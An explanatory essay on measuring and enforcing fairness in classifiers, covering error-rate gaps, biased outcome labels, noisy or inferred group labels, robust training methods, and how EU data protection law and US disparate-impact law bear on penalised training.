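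In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends the use of error rates to assess fairness. She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She prefers to measure the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system balances the harms from the two kinds of error. She thinks a difference in this ratio between groups is a good reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself.

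Her measure can conflict with equalised odds. The invented classifier makes 90 false positives and 120 false negatives in group 0, and the reverse in group 1. Equalising the error rates at 0.23 changes these to 138 false positives and 92 false negatives in group 0, and the reverse in group 1. This reverses the imbalance and makes it larger if the ratio compares numbers of mistakes, but removes it if the ratio compares the two rates.

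Grant (2023) goes further in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that fair procedure requires a revised version of equalised odds and that this version escapes several objections to the standard one. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) respond to Hedden in *People Are Not Coins*. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas predictions about people usually come from data about other, similar people. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that fails for coins may still apply to defendants or borrowers.

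Hedden's example refutes the claim that every difference in error rates is unfair, but it shows little about a bank or a court, where nobody knows a person's true risk and the data may describe one group better than another. A gap there is a reason to look for missing features, too little data or a badly placed threshold. Similarly, Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures for diagnosing problems but object to using them to select the model. A penalty goes further than diagnosis because it pushes the model to reduce the gap whatever the cause.

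Equal rates can also be unfair when the same mistake does more harm to one group. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) gives the example of a wrongly refused loan, which hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, and proposes equalising expected harm instead of the rate. If a wrongful refusal harms people in one group twice as much, that group's FNR would need to be half the other's, say 0.10 against 0.20. A developer could build this into a penalty by multiplying each group's rate by the estimated harm of an error to that group, but would need a defensible estimate. Ramnarayan notes that the number of labelled examples required grows quickly if harm depends on many characteristics.

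### When the labels are biased

All of these measures assume that the recorded label is correct. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used records of new offences, which miss offences the police never learn about. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite health systems that used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for illness, and so underestimated the needs of people with poor access to care.

A hypothetical example shows how true error rates can differ between groups even when the measured rates are equal. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. The police arrest all the reoffenders in group 1 but only a random half of those in group 0. They arrest nobody who is innocent, and the developer has only arrests to use as labels.

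| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 60 | 120 |
| Measured FNR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Not arrested | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Measured FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| People who did not reoffend | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 120 |
| True FPR | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The measured rates satisfy equalised odds. But 200 of the 800 people in group 0 without an arrest did reoffend, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from the reoffenders whom the police arrested. It flags 70% of them too, so 140 reoffenders count as false positives in the data, and only 20 of group 0's 160 apparent false positives are real. People who did not reoffend are six times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 0.

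A penalty would do harm here. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.20 and a true FNR of 0.30 in both groups would have a measured FPR of 0.325 in group 0, because it would flag 140 uncaught reoffenders and 120 innocent people out of the 800 recorded as not reoffending. The penalty would then push that group's scores down, as if the classifier were biased against it. The segmentation study with shrunken outlines found the same weakness in trained networks.

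Calibration is no safer from label errors. In the table, 140 of the 300 people flagged in group 0 have an arrest on record, so the measured PPV is 47%, but the true PPV is 93% (280 of 300). Caps and minimum rates also depend on the labels. Demographic parity has other faults, but it does not use the labels, which is one argument for it where the records are very poor.

An auditor who suspects under-recording can test how much it would matter. Let c be the share of group 0's offences that lead to arrest, and assume that arrests are random among offenders. At c = 0.5, the true FPR in group 0 is 0.03, as in the table. At c = 0.8, there would be 50 uncaught reoffenders, 35 of them flagged, and the true FPR would be 125/750, or about 0.17. An auditor who knew only that c lies between 0.5 and 0.8 should report a range of 0.03 to 0.17 for group 0, compared with 0.20 for group 1. If the police are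 also more likely to catch offenders with high scores, the measured FNR is wrong too, and the auditor needs a separate estimate for the offenders the police miss.

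## What must be known about people's group membership?

To compute the penalty, a developer must know the group and the true label of people in the training data. The finished classifier needs each new person's group only if the developer made group one of the features, whereas post-processing with group thresholds always needs it.

### Using the group to make decisions

Bechavod and Ligett include the protected attribute as a feature, so their classifier uses it in every decision. Zafar and colleagues need the attribute to calculate their covariance during training, but can leave it out of the features. In their COMPAS experiments, however, they included race as a feature for every method, and Bechavod and Ligett adopted the same features. The small losses of accuracy on that dataset therefore come from classifiers that used each defendant's race, and a court that had to ignore race might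 lose more accuracy.

Leaving the group out of the features cannot improve the best achievable combination of accuracy and error-rate gaps, and may worsen it, because a classifier that has the group as a feature can always ignore it. In the earlier example of a court's classifier, training could bring the penalty to zero by deducting 0.9 from every score in group 1. Without the group as a feature, and with the age parameter unchanged, the parameter for prior arrests would have to fall from 0.4 to −0.05 instead, and the classifier would lose most of the information that arrests provide about reoffending.

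In one of Zafar and colleagues' simulations, mentioned earlier, using group membership raised accuracy by five points. That comparison is fair because the gaps in error rates were about equally small with and without it. In the population where one group had more errors of both kinds, using group membership raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.77, but the FPR gap was also larger, at 0.14 instead of 0.01. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed both gaps in that population, but accuracy was only 0.67.

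Using group membership as a feature can also reduce one gap while widening another. In a third population, where only the FPRs differed, a constraint on the FPR gap left accuracy at 0.85 when the group was a feature, but the FNR gap grew from zero to 0.25. Lowering every score in one group reduces its false positives but adds false negatives. When the group was not a feature, the same constraint reduced accuracy to 0.80 and left the FNRs equal.

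A classifier that isn't given people's group can still respond to it indirectly, through features that differ between groups. If those features identified everyone's group with certainty, Song and colleagues' formulas for the best penalised classifier would give the same thresholds whether or not the classifier was given the group.

### Missing group labels

If a person's group is unknown, the developer can leave that person out of the penalty but keep them in the ordinary loss. When group labels are missing at random, this makes the measured gap between groups noisier without shifting the rates. If three quarters of the group labels are missing, the gap's standard error doubles.

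However, people who decline to state their group may differ from those who answer. Suppose half of the true negatives in group 1 decline, and the FPR is 0.20 among those who answer and 0.40 among those who decline. The group's true FPR is 0.30, but the developer measures 0.20. If group 0's FPR is also 0.20, the penalty is zero even though the true rates differ. Tomar's audit of census data does not test this harder case, because it hides labels completely at random and keeps the full set for evaluation.

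Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a neural network for fairness by dividing up its internal representation of each example. On the CelebA photographs, it produced these gaps in demographic parity:

| Group labels in training | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no fairness method | 52.8 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 |
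| 30% wrong | 53.1 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 |

The method still helped a little when 70% of the labels were missing, but it didn't help at all when 30% were wrong. A developer who can tell which labels are doubtful may therefore do better to discard them. However, the experiment did not use an error-rate penalty, which random mistakes may affect less.

### Wrong group labels

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) lists several sources of wrong group labels. Survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination, records go out of date, and developers without labels may infer them from postcodes or with another classifier.

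Random mistakes make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people whose true label is negative, with FPRs of 0.10 and 0.30, and a clerical error swaps the group labels of a random 20% of each:

| | Labelled group 0 | Labelled group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real members of group 0, wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
| Real members of group 1, wrongly flagged | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
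| Measured FPR | 0.14 | 0.26 |

If a share p of the group labels in two equally sized groups is swapped at random, the measured gap is 1 − 2p times the true one. With 20% of the labels swapped, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.12, and with half of them swapped, the measured gap disappears.

Errors in group labels distort the measured gap more when one group is small. If group 1 had only 200 of the 2,000 true negatives, most of the people labelled group 1 would really belong to group 0, and the measured gap would be 0.056.

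Random swaps of group labels weaken the penalty but don't reverse its direction. In the example with equal groups, an absolute penalty with weight λ acts like one with weight 0.6λ on the true gap, so a developer who knows the error rate can raise λ to compensate. Closing the measured gap completely also closes the true one. A developer who limits the gap instead of penalising it has to tighten the limit, from 0.05 to 0.03 in this example. Wang and colleagues credit Lamy and colleagues with the general result that tightening the limit is enough when there are two groups.

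All of this assumes that a mistake in the group label has nothing to do with the classifier's decision, once the true group and true label are fixed. Inferred labels often break that assumption. Say a developer labels everyone in the east of a city as group 0 and everyone in the west as group 1, which is right for 80% of each group. These are the true negatives whom the classifier wrongly flags:

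| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80 of 800 | 90 of 200 | 170 of 1,000 |
| West | 10 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 170 of 1,000 |
| FPR in both districts together | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The districts have equal FPRs, so the penalty is zero, but the true gap between the groups is 0.16. Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. If the classifier relied heavily on the district, and its FPR was 0.10 for everyone in the east and 0.35 for everyone in the west, the measured gap would be 0.25 and the true gap 0.15.

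Wang and colleagues show that if the labelled groups have the right sizes and a share γ of a group's members have the wrong label, that group's true rate can differ from the measured one by at most γ. With 20% wrong in each district, group 1's measured FPR of 0.17 means its true FPR could be as high as 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.37, though it is actually 0.25.

They also propose two ways of training that guard against the worst case. The first, distributionally robust optimisation, requires the classifier to meet its fairness limit for every possible group that differs from the labelled one by no more than γ. In the example, the classifier would have to allow for an FPR of 0.37 in group 1.

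The second, called soft group assignments, uses more information. From a small sample with both true and inferred labels, the developer estimates how often each inferred label is wrong. In the example, 80% of the true negatives in the west and 20% of those in the east belong to group 1. The developer does not know which people these are, so training allows for the worst case, in which all 170 people flagged in each district belong to group 1. The group's FPR would then be 340/1,000 = 0.34, slightly less pessimistic than 0.37.

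Both figures are at least twice the overall FPR of 0.17. A developer who insisted on near-equality in the worst case would therefore need a model with very few false positives in either group, which would probably miss many more true positives.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Adult, with equal opportunity for three racial groups, and on the Taiwanese credit card data, with equalised odds for three levels of education. They randomly assigned between 10% and 50% of people to a wrong group. Both robust methods met the limits for the true groups on average at every level of noise. Training that used the noisy labels as if they were correct broke the limits by more as the noise increased. The robust methods, especially distributionally robust optimisation, made more errors.

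This evidence is useful but limited. Even with no fairness constraint, the worst group exceeded its limit by only 0.023 on Adult, with a standard error of 0.016, and by 0.026 on the credit data, so there was little unfairness to remove. The mistakes were also random, which is the easier case. The version of soft assignments with a proof of convergence is too slow for practical use, so the experiments used an approximation that has no such proof.

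For most developers, the sample with both labels is the most valuable part of the method. If it also includes true outcomes and the classifier's decisions, they can use it to check the error-rate gap without relying on inferred labels.

### European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A developer who penalises the gap in error rates between women and men therefore has to follow only the ordinary rules on personal data, while one who penalises a gap between ethnic groups needs a specific legal basis.

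Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

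Article 4a, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
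- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The article now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. It covers them only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension permits them to check for bias but does not require it.

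The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that it be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and legislators restored the stricter wording.

By contrast, many of the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 or 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new regulation's preamble states that providers should be able to rely on Article 4a before then, so that they can prepare.

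A company may therefore use ethnic data to correct bias if it meets the conditions, but how they apply to penalised training is less certain. Adding a penalty can naturally be read as "correction", but the company would have to explain why nothing less intrusive would work. The Bechavod-Ligett penalty has an advantage here because training needs only the average features of each group's true negatives and true positives, which the developer can calculate once. Choosing the penalty's weight by the true gaps in error rates still requires knowing each person's group.

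The deletion rule may make later checks difficult. If the company changes the threshold, it has to measure both gaps again, and by then it may have deleted the data it needs. The ban on sharing could also make it harder to hire an outside auditor.

A classifier that takes ethnicity as an input is harder to justify under Article 4a than one that uses it only in training. The company would need the ethnicity of every new applicant, and would have to explain why a classifier without that input was not good enough. Group thresholds are harder to justify for the same reasons. Article 4a also covers only whether a company may process the data, while discrimination law determines whether the resulting decisions are lawful.

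### United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* defines disparate impact as a statistically significant effect of a neutral-looking policy on a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. It has also been part of housing and credit law.

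A classifier with equal error rates can still have a disparate impact, which usually concerns how often each group receives a favourable decision. The alternative to the invented classifier has equal error rates of 0.23 but still flags 45% of group 0 and 55% of group 1.

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), turned federal policy against disparate-impact claims. It aims to eliminate them "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to make enforcement a low priority, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). The order's reasoning is that the threat of liability pushes businesses to "consider race and engage in racial balancing".

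The order also revoked presidential approval of disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, adds that the order pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier settlements. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. The order may also affect state law because it tells the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability* notes.

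An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of Title VII and employees can still sue over it. For a developer, the order makes federal action over an unequal result less likely and draws attention to the opposite risk, that a remedy that considers race is itself disparate treatment.

That risk is greatest when the classifier uses race to decide. Two applicants who are identical except for race can then receive different decisions, which Zafar and colleagues define as disparate treatment. In hiring, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex.

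It is unsettled whether a classifier that uses race only in training avoids disparate treatment. It meets Zafar and colleagues' definition because it gives the same decision to any two people with the same features. But that definition is mathematical, and a court might also ask why the classifier weighs the features as it does. In the earlier example, the penalty would reduce the parameter for prior arrests because the two groups' arrest records differ. And if the features reveal race almost perfectly, the classifier can make nearly the same decisions as one that uses a separate threshold for each group.

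Both sides could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of how candidates of different races had scored, and the Court ruled this unlawful disparate treatment. The Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A developer could argue that penalised training is part of designing the test. The argument would probably be weaker for an employer that had already scored its applicants, disliked the racial pattern and retrained the classifier to change who got the jobs.
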